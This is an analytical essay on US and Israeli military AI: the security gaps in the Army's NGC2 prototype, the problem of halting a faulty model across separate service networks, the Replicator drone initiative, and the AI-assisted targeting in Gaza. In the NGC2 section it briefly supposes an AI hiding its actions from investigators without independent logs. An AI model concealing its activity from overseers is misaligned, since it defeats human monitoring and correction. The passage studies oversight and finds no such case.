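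The Pentagon had a joint team to coordinate these efforts, and it had produced strategies, plans and designs. Air Force officials told GAO that these documents hadn't changed how they thought about command and control. The team's leaders considered some of the largest obstacles, such as overly restrictive classification, beyond their purview. GAO warned that organizations might spend time building things that others had already fielded, but it didn't estimate the cost. It also found successes. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting methods from the Chief Digital and AI Office's experiments. GAO's page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open.

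The Pentagon's research office worked with Indo-Pacific Command to prototype a joint tool to help commanders coordinate attacks across the services. The tool languished after prototyping and is now going to the Air Force as a program, while the Army builds its own network with a heavy emphasis on targeting, according to a Washington Times (2026) report on a later GAO audit. This is roughly what Schneider would have predicted. The services also opposed giving the research office more control over their technology budgets, which they said would cause delays and "restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree," as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The deputy secretary had earlier tried to work around this sort of resistance by running Replicator from her own office.

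### The Army's prototype

The Army's main project is now Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). It combines radios and satellite links, computing hardware, shared data, and applications that soldiers use on tablets and in command posts. AI tools search the data and help commanders decide what to do. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a weapons and software company, about $100 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Lockheed Martin developed a second version in parallel. Anduril said its prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the award. During a live-fire exercise in Colorado, soldiers used the company's software to fire 26 howitzer missions.

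On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, wrote an internal memo that called for treating it as "very high risk." BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters story, describes the main problems. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need to know. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One of these had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy might gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

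Chiulli blamed what seemed to him to be the Army's "rush to get capabilities into the system" with no real oversight, in a passage Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. This is unusually direct evidence of haste from an official with access to the system, but it is one person's impression. Chiulli also had reason to be severe, because officials in his kind of job must sign for the risk of a breach.

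Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform but did not address the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks.

Much of this is reasonable, since a prototype is the right place to find defects and the Army found these before it used the system in a war. But access controls and activity logs are basic protections, and soldiers were already using the prototype without them, so the Army could not learn what they had done before the fix by repairing the logs later.

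By the summer of 2026 the Army had tightened its checks. In July, the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a large mock battle in the Mojave Desert, with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) cites officials as saying that every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the operational environment. When monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application during testing, they quarantined it automatically while staff investigated. Connectivity problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "ready but not done."

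The test also exposed simpler problems. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that soldiers cooled overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and that their new drones weren't connected to the network. Army leaders still judged the test a success. The Army had already chosen Anduril over Lockheed in June to lead work on the shared data layer. In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend it, starting with I Corps in the Pacific.

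GAO found in *Army Modernization* (2026) that the Army had not estimated the project's total cost or scheduled which units would get the network in each year after 2027. The Army had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 and tentatively planned to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO was more positive about the development method, in which the Army collects soldiers' comments at frequent tests and revises the requirements. Patriot's designers had done far too little of that. The Army also rated the prototypes' technical risk as low, but this rating concerns whether the companies can build them, so it doesn't contradict Chiulli's warning about security.

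### Did rivalry make anyone hurry?

The Army hurried with NGC2, but there is little sign that it did so to beat the Navy or the Air Force. Its officials told GAO that the network's forerunner was an immediate response to lessons from the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Army deliberately set up the open competition, which was between Anduril and Lockheed. Since November 2025, Pentagon policy has also made speed the organizing principle of buying weapons and changed how the department rewards acquisition officials.

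Funding can also slow the rollout. Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, the commander of I Corps, hoped to have NGC2 throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, reported that this depended on resources he didn't control and that Congress had not yet settled the budget.

The best argument that rivalry speeds up innovation comes from older history. In the Hoover Institution's version of her chapter, Schneider writes that innovation picked up when Congress made the services compete to develop platforms. In the 1950s, for example, the Army and the Air Force rapidly built two very similar missiles, Jupiter and Thor, at the same time. But both services also feared that the Soviet Union was ahead, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from their rivalry. If rivalry were the main cause, a service should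 speed up after a competitor bids for its mission, whereas a foreign threat should speed up all the services at about the same time, whatever their rivals were doing.

The Predator comes closest to fitting the rivalry explanation, since the Air Force took it on while the Army was interested. But the Air Force then expanded the fleet too slowly for Gates, so rivalry helps explain who owned the drone but not how quickly it reached troops. Rivalry is also a much better explanation for why there are several command networks than for the Army's rush.

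Duplication could still lead indirectly to premature fielding, because separate networks need separate testing and security reviews, and few people can do that work well. None of the audits measured whether duplication had this effect.

### Stopping AI across separate networks

Suppose the Army, Navy and Air Force all use the same commercial AI model, and an Army unit discovers that it misidentifies a certain kind of vehicle. To stop the model everywhere, someone needs to know which systems run it, which version each has, and what it has already done. They also need a technical way to switch it off and the authority to order every service to do so. GAO didn't examine this problem, but several of its findings are relevant. The services and commands don't widely share lessons from their experiments, data sits on networks with different classification rules, and the Chief Digital and AI Office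 doesn't expect to create a single department-wide data layer. The AFA, an Air Force advocacy group, asks in *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* whether that office has enough power to integrate the services' very different programs.

The Pentagon's ethical principles require it to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. With separate networks, it may be able to do so only one system at a time, and each handover takes time. Officials at XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day and that they believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. At that rate, a warning that took a day to pass from one service to another could arrive after the faulty model had processed thousands of targets.

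That would already be a loss of control. The missing logs in the Army's prototype would have mattered even more if a model had been hiding its actions, because investigators would have needed an independent record to catch it. However, the memo concerned human users and hackers, and contains no evidence that any AI in the system was misaligned.

Separate networks also improve safety by containing failures. A corrupted update or a hacker inside the Army's system can't easily reach a Navy ship that doesn't share its software. A single network would let commanders issue a stop order from one place, but it would also give an enemy a single target, and a fault could spread through it faster than people could respond. Charles Perrow warned about this kind of tight coupling. Some GAO interviewees also worried that the department could become locked in to certain vendors for key capabilities.

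The services could do the most to make AI easier to halt by keeping a common list of the models they run, recording the models' activity in a form that others can read, and agreeing in advance on who can order a shutdown. These steps are narrower than building a single network, and they would still have limits in the Pacific, where the Army expects units to be thousands of miles apart and often cut off. NGC2 can run without a connection to the cloud so that those units can keep fighting, but a unit out of contact could then go on using a faulty model until someone reached it.

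## Replicator and its two-year deadline

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field attritable autonomous systems by the "multiple thousands in multiple domains," such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. She had not yet chosen any drones for it. Hicks wanted masses of cheap drones to help offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

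Hicks and Aaron Sherman, then her speechwriter, later described the planning in *Move Fast and Scale*, a history from June 2026. Their account is weak evidence of how Replicator turned out, because they are defending their own work and both left the Pentagon seven months before the deadline. It is much more reliable about their motives, partly because they admit to tactics that a critic could use against them.

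### Where the deadline came from

The two-year limit came largely from the budget calendar. The Pentagon normally plans and funds purchases about two years ahead. Hicks saw the five-year spending plan starting in fiscal 2025 as the Biden administration's last major chance to put money into autonomy, and she expected Congress to agree only if it could already see mature technology and companies able to build it in quantity. To check whether the timetable was feasible, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of autonomous weapons policy, and a few others then reviewed programs that already had funding or soon would, and concluded that enough of them could be ready in time. The review was genuine, but most of the people who did it supported the idea, and they did it before the services had nominated any particular drone.

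One precedent was the Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy armored truck that Robert Gates rushed to troops as defense secretary. Casualties were about 75 percent lower in MRAPs than in Humvees. GAO called the program a success and noted that the Pentagon had produced, tested and fielded the trucks all at once, but had relied only on proven technology. Hicks and Sherman concede that the MRAP was a ready-made product with no emerging technology. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the same haste is safe with autonomous drones, though it does show that people can also die because equipment arrives late.

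Hicks kept the plan secret from most of the Pentagon. Her adviser Joy Shanaberger first presented it to her as a "Trojan Horse." The team circulated a charter for the steering group that would run the initiative, and the services and commands agreed to it, but the charter didn't mention the name Replicator or that the first project would be attritable drones. The service secretaries' offices received the full text of the speech only the evening before Hicks gave it. Hicks and Sherman write that they didn't want to give colleagues a chance to "water down, delay, or otherwise handicap" the plan. They compare her to the Soviet submarine captain in *The Hunt for Red October*, who writes to his superiors that he is defecting so that his officers can't turn back.

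Hicks had good reason to expect resistance, given how the services had treated earlier drones. But secrecy silenced officers who knew that a certain drone wouldn't be ready in two years, as well as those protecting a budget, until after the Pentagon had publicly committed to a date.

The team also wrote the press guidance before it designed the program, a method borrowed from Amazon. Hicks and Sherman think this kept other officials from adding requirements later, which often makes Pentagon programs late and expensive. It also meant that the program was held to its public promise, which included a number of systems and a date but not what the drones had to be able to do.

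### How the Pentagon chose the drones

Before the Pentagon buys something new, a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a service usually each confirm in turn that there is a valid need for it. Confirming the need and selecting a system can take one to two years. For Replicator, the officials confirmed the need together on a secure call. Meanwhile, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology companies, matched the services' nominations to the commands' needs. Other staff studied how many drones each factory could make and looked for existing contracts and spare money. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met with senior leaders every quarter to remove obstacles. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the speech.

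In a 2024 speech Hicks insisted that this was not "concurrency," the practice of building a weapon before its design is finished. She had a point, because having three offices confirm the same need one after another takes months and finds no faults in a drone. Doing it in one call therefore adds little safety risk. Shortening tests would be riskier, because some faults appear only with time and use. Hicks and Sherman include the testing community among the many offices they wanted to share responsibility and urgency, but they give no example of a test that anyone shortened or skipped.

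At the first senior meeting, in September 2023, some service leaders wanted more market research before they chose anything, which looks like ordinary prudence. Another wanted a definition of "attritable" that wouldn't conflict with their service's other plans, which looks more like a service guarding its programs. According to Hicks and Sherman, the group largely agreed after 90 minutes.

The services nominated the drones and ran the purchases, mainly because Senate appropriators disliked money that the defense secretary's staff controlled, and because Hicks thought that Gates's central task force had sped up drone deliveries without changing how the services behaved afterwards. For the second group of systems, which Hicks approved in mid-2024, anyone who nominated new hardware had to find the money for it, so the services had a reason not to propose drones they didn't really want.

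Hicks and Sherman argue that would-be reformers must see that the rewards of reform outweigh the risks, and that once the first supporters succeed, their reputations and "career rewards" will win over others. They also acknowledge that an official who champions a failed project can suffer for it. These incentives probably help overcome the caution of a large bureaucracy, but they also give a project's champions a personal interest in its looking successful. Hicks and Sherman's answer is for senior leaders to keep watching after the launch. But they also observe that political and military leaders seldom stay in their jobs for even one full cycle of carrying out a program. Hicks left in January 2025, after saying publicly that Replicator was on track.

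### A billion dollars, slowly

The Pentagon put Replicator's cost at about $1 billion over fiscal 2024 and 2025. It first asked to shift $300 million from other accounts, secured $200 million in appropriations for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late. For 2025 it passed no regular defense budget, and a stopgap law largely froze spending at the previous year's levels.

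The Pentagon caused some of the delays itself. DIU was founded to deal with commercial firms and had never had the authority to classify information, so another office had to write Replicator's secrecy rules, which took until the spring of 2024. The Pentagon also reviewed its suppliers' cybersecurity before naming them, and strengthened it where necessary. The first drones reached units in May 2024 or soon after.

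In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, announced Replicator 2, which would buy defenses against small drones. This time Hicks and Grady let the services and commands examine several possible topics before Austin chose one. In August 2025 his successor, Pete Hegseth, moved the work to a new counter-drone organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force did not announce its first Replicator 2 purchase until January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's decision. The administration changed in between, so the delay isn't a fair test of whether open consultation is slower than secrecy.

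### What had arrived by August 2025

In DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, T.S. Allen, who had directed the first Replicator effort at DIU, said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left in the summer of 2025. He added that thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line." The Pentagon refused to give DefenseScoop any figures. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified but seemed to be in the hundreds.

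The Wall Street Journal found several causes. Some of the systems the Pentagon selected were "unfinished or existed only as a concept," as quoted in Responsible Statecraft. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in large numbers. The Pentagon also had trouble connecting the drones to its existing command systems and buying software that could direct many kinds of drone in an attack.

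The unfinished systems are hard to reconcile with Hicks's claim to have avoided concurrency. However, selecting a drone did not mean giving it to soldiers, and a drone that existed only as a concept could not hurt anyone. The faults described here mostly kept drones out of the field. If the team had spent longer on market research, as some service leaders had asked, it might have learned sooner which companies couldn't deliver.

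Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether industry delivered enough by the deadline or, if it didn't, why. They think the Pentagon may have reached the goal since then. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides," and in December of that year the head of Indo-Pacific Command, the main customer, described it as "very much alive," but neither gave a number. Hicks and Sherman also argue that Replicator was never only about drones, because it was supposed to attract larger investments. They estimate that a law President Trump signed in July 2025 put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had started to buy. That is decent evidence that Replicator, or the war in Ukraine, changed minds about drones, but not that the drones work.

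An independent answer to that question may exist, but the public can't read it. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), issued on September 2, assessed whether the first group of systems could meet Indo-Pacific Command's operational needs. The office released only the title and date, noting that the text contains classified information and that no redacted version is available. The Congressional Research Service had raised doubts about whether the drones could fly far enough for the Pacific and cope with its weather. In January 2026, four months after the evaluation was issued, the research service still described the inspector general's work on these matters as ongoing.

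The secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since China would benefit from knowing which drones can't fly in heavy rain. But it also leaves the number of drones as almost the only public measure of success. That number is a poor measure, because a few hundred drones that can cross long stretches of ocean might be more useful to Indo-Pacific Command than several thousand that can't.

### The drone boats

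In July 2025 the Navy held a test off California to show off the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

In a more dangerous accident a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention. According to Taiwan News, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside companies' autonomy software.

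DIU had acquired technology for these tests. After the July collision, it indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software, according to two people cited in a Reuters report in Dawn. The Pentagon has confirmed that Replicator includes uncrewed boats but hasn't named the models, so it's unclear whether these two accidents were part of Replicator. They did involve the same office and the kind of technology that Replicator was trying to speed up.

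The Navy found these faults in tests, which are meant to expose them, and DIU stopped the contract even though Replicator's deadline was only weeks away. The deadline was probably not DIU's only concern. But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was making dozens of boats a month, The Independent reported. The Navy was buying many hulls before it had dependable software to steer them. A reasonable argument for this is that software is easier to update after delivery than a hull, but the argument only holds if the Navy keeps the boats away from crowded water until the software is ready.

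The capsizing also shows a limit to the idea of attritable systems. Commanders can accept losing a cheap boat, but its low price doesn't limit the harm it can do to people nearby. Nobody could stop the BlackSea vessel in the few seconds when it accelerated. This small loss of control came from a breakdown between two companies' software rather than from a machine with aims of its own.

### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

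In autumn 2025 the Pentagon confirmed that it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization under Special Operations Command. DAWG received $226 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

All but $1 billion of this depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass certain budget measures. In September 2026, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs DAWG, told a conference that he didn't know whether the money would come, and that his group would lose momentum if it didn't get "something" (Breaking Defense, *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, 2026). *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) had reported in June that the Pentagon might cut older,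 expensive conventional weapons to protect the drones if reconciliation failed. In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

Senate appropriators offered far less. Their draft bill, released in November, would provide an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even if the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get about 7 percent of what the administration wanted. The committee also spread the money across the services, as Senate appropriators had preferred in 2023. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that progress on drones and other priorities requires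 steady annual increases and can't come from "one-time infusions of cash alone." The bill was still a draft almost two months into the fiscal year it was supposed to fund.

Congress tried to speed the Pentagon up as well as slow it down. The House version of the annual defense policy bill proposed accounts and standards to speed up purchases of autonomous systems, and the Senate version would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. It would be the first combatant command organized around a technology (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September. By December, a Pentagon memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

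The best public figures on what troops have received come from the Middle East. In November the Pentagon announced that one of its offices had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command during 2026, at a cost of about $782 million (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). That total is several times Replicator's goal, but more than 24,000 of the systems were defenses against drones. The rest included over 1,300 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target, and more than 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vessels. The Pentagon did not specify how many of these, if any, came from Replicator's original contracts, and Replicator's first customer was in the Pacific.

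Across all its programs, the Pentagon has fielded thousands of attack drones. It plans to buy many more, including about 60,000 small drones through the separate Drone Dominance Program, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The public does not know whether Replicator itself delivered its "multiple thousands."

### How autonomous are they?

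The Pentagon used the word "autonomous" for everything from a drone that can hold its course when the radio link fails to a group of drones that divides up targets among its members and attacks them without further orders. The public record contains far more evidence of the first, more modest kind of autonomy.

Officials have confirmed that the drones include the Switchblade 600, the Altius-600, the Ghost-X and the C-100. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that can circle while its operator looks for a target. It can fly to an area by itself, but a soldier normally watches the video and picks the target. Used that way, it counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and doesn't need the senior review.

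The second group of Replicator purchases was mainly meant to provide the more ambitious kind of autonomy. The Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control, so that different drones could work together even where an enemy was jamming communications. The Pentagon had a lot of trouble with this software. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves to carry out a mission, would probably require further advances in AI, communications or both.

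Marks's conference remarks suggest that in September many troops were still a long way from having software that could direct a mixed fleet of drones. When he visited the 20th Special Forces Group in Alabama, he heard that the unit was operating six to eight different drone systems, each of which required its own skills. He wanted to standardize on one or two. Software that could direct all of them would solve most or all of this problem. But Marks also said that all of DAWG's own systems are classified, so DAWG may have tested or fielded something far more capable.

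This limits what we can learn from Replicator about losing control of AI. If most of the drones still rely on a soldier to choose the target, buying thousands of them quickly mainly puts the budget and bystanders at risk. The risk of losing control would grow if DAWG later added targeting software to drones that units already owned, because a software update attracts less attention than a new weapon. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* warned that the Pentagon was already combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate." This worry is plausible, but the public record of Replicator contains no example of it.

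### Did the deadline cause haste?

The deadline clearly affected the Pentagon's choices. It led officials to favor drones that companies could supposedly deliver within two years, and it led Hicks to announce the program before she knew what it would buy. It probably also encouraged officials to accept some systems that weren't ready. If Replicator had delivered thousands of those drones on time, it would be a strong example of premature fielding.

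Replicator missed its two-year deadline mostly because the drones were hard to make and the software didn't work well enough. Late budgets probably contributed. No public report describes a unit going into combat with a Replicator drone whose faults the Pentagon hadn't yet found. That is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary program because so much of the record is classified, but the available evidence suggests delay more than haste.

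Missing the deadline also seems to have done the effort very little harm. DIU lost control of Replicator, but the administration then asked Congress for a vastly larger sum for its successor. Officials could reasonably conclude that ambitious announcements help attract money even when results are late. That would make them more willing to set another deadline and to miss it. They would then have little reason to field a faulty drone just to be on time, unless the people in charge of the next program start to lose their jobs over the number delivered.

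Training could become the more serious problem if the money arrives. The Congressional Research Service asked how many people the Pentagon would need to operate thousands of drones and how it would train them. The Army didn't prepare Patriot crews for the known errors of that system, even though it was the only one they had to learn.

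## Israel's AI-assisted target production in Gaza

Commanders in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) judged some intelligence staff by the number of targets they produced, according to people who served there, much as outsiders mostly judged Replicator by the number of drones it delivered. Two AI tools helped the staff produce more targets. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel," proposes buildings and other sites to bomb. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

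The IDF used both tools in Gaza after October 7, 2023, when Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. By late December 2024, the Israeli campaign had killed more than 45,000 people, according to Gaza health ministry figures in Country News. Most of the officers who have described the tools did so anonymously because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without the government's approval.

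### How the tools work

The fullest account of Habsora comes from a Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished in December 2024. The software combines hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

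Habsora also proposes the family homes of suspected militants and what the army calls "power targets," according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Power targets are high-rises, banks and other civilian buildings. Intelligence sources say the army bombs them to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

Lavender probably uses a technique called positive unlabeled learning. Engineers give the software data on people whom the IDF already considers militants. The software finds what these people have in common, then ranks everyone else by how closely they match those traits. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can frequent changes of phone or address. Human Rights Watch objects that such behavior can be innocent. Changes of phone or address are also weak evidence during a war, when people flee their homes and borrow each other's phones. Officers choose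 the score above which someone becomes a potential target, so the number of potential targets depends on their decision as well as on the software.

### From an output to a strike

Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for a proposed target. A senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it before it entered the "target bank," the list of sites and people the air force could attack. The IDF seldom bombed people in their homes unless they were senior commanders. After October 7 it decided to allow such strikes on every member of Hamas's military wing, which expanded the list of people who could be bombed at home from a few dozen to tens of thousands.

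Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. According to the article, when the Lavender system marked an alleged junior militant, an officer checked that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. The officer then added the name to tracking software, such as "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when the man seemed to have come home. Officers compared the number of civilians likely to die with a preset limit. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night, and usually with an unguided bomb because guided bombs were expensive and scarce. Sometimes the man was no longer there, and nobody had checked before the strike.

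A soldier told the Post how his unit estimated civilian deaths for a campaign against about 50 buildings. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided the total by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the case went to a commander. The formula left out children without phones and people whose phone batteries had died.

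### The pressure for more targets

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine for its November 2023 article *‘A mass assassination factory’* that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The IDF had set up a targets division in 2019 to solve this problem with AI. The IDF's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

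Kochavi's comparison exaggerates the change. The IDF struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 51 days in 2014, so it can't have depended on producing 50 a year. He was probably comparing slow peacetime research on new targets with production in the middle of a war. Still, output rose. The IDF hit about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or more than 400 a day, without running out of targets. Some of this increase came from the decision to bomb junior militants at home, which would have lengthened the target list whatever software the IDF used.

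The push to rely on AI began before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, in 2021, had written a book in which he described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Under him and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, three people told the Post. By October 2023, about 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier.

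Some officers doubted the software's accuracy. An internal audit found that some of the language software misunderstood Arabic slang. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software couldn't tell when they meant the fruit. Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so the commanders had no way to treat the software's findings with more skepticism.

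Two former senior commanders think the focus on AI contributed to the surprise of October 7 by making it harder for junior analysts to warn their superiors. An analyst who had found Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with Unit 8200's top commanders in time. The former commanders may have their own reasons to blame their successors. But if the unit did remove skeptics, this is one of the clearest cases of a defense organization penalizing officers for doubting AI.

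During the war, a member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." A senior officer identified as B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more targets. Another officer noticed that the number of attacks had fallen and added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later considered this a serious decision for someone of his rank.

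### The sample check

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and concluded that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham, the army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. Four of his sources said that the list of potential targets reached some 37,000 people at its peak, though the number changed with the threshold for marking someone. If the sample's 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not affiliated with Hamas.

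A random sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points. But the estimate applies only to the threshold in use when the sample was taken. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, his unit attacked at a lower threshold, and at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative led the system to flag police and civil defense workers. The error rate was probably higher then, but the army would have needed a new sample after each change to measure it.

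The sample also couldn't reveal a mistake in the definition itself. Someone who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted such people as correct results.

The remaining human check, listening for a male voice, would miss the most common error. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

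He still defended the software because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost someone on October 7. Another officer argued that there was no time in a war to investigate every junior militant. These officers knew that Lavender made mistakes and accepted a known error rate in exchange for speed, so automation bias doesn't fully explain why they relied on it.

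### The Israeli military's account

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people officers could attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. It also said most of its munitions were precision-guided, and rejected the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

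The IDF's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The IDF may mean that the software only ranks people and an analyst makes the identification, but that would be a very narrow reading of "predict."

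Much of the rest of the reply describes what the rules require, which doesn't show what officers did. IDF directives may have required an independent check that some units skipped. But Abraham's sources say the army authorized them to skip it, which contradicts the IDF's account. The scale of production is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers.

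### What other reporters have confirmed

Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper's report on Lavender isn't independent confirmation. Later stories that give the 90 percent figure, such as one in Ynetnews, rely on the same interviews.

The Post's investigation is better evidence. It drew on documents and more than a dozen people, though some could also have spoken to Abraham. Its sources confirmed that Lavender gives people a percentage score. They said the army initially required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. At certain times, they said, officers checked only that the target was male. In some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation. The Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from either tool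 took between three minutes and five hours. This doesn't rule out the 20 seconds B. described for junior men on Lavender's list, but it suggests his experience wasn't typical of all targets.

Human Rights Watch separately confirmed that the IDF has a tool that works as "Where's Daddy?" is reported to work, and Kochavi gave his figures of 50 and 100 on the record. But the public evidence for the sample check, the 10 percent error rate and the 37,000 people comes from Abraham's six officers, and the evidence for the 20-second review comes from B. alone. Two of the officers' accounts also conflict on dates. One said that mass strikes on junior militants lasted only a week or two from the start of the war, while another said that the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked only when ground troops entered Gaza weeks later.

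### Errors, policy or a demand for output

Software errors, policy choices about civilian deaths and pressure to produce targets could each have caused many civilian deaths, and discussions of Lavender often fail to distinguish them.

Software errors can't account for the early bombing, though there is evidence that they occurred. If they were the main cause of the deaths, many of the dead should be people whom Lavender misidentified and their families, and better software should have saved most of the victims. But in the first five days, before the reported sample check, the IDF struck 2,687 targets and classed about half of them as power targets. It chose those buildings for what they were, so mistakes about who was a militant had little effect on the choice.

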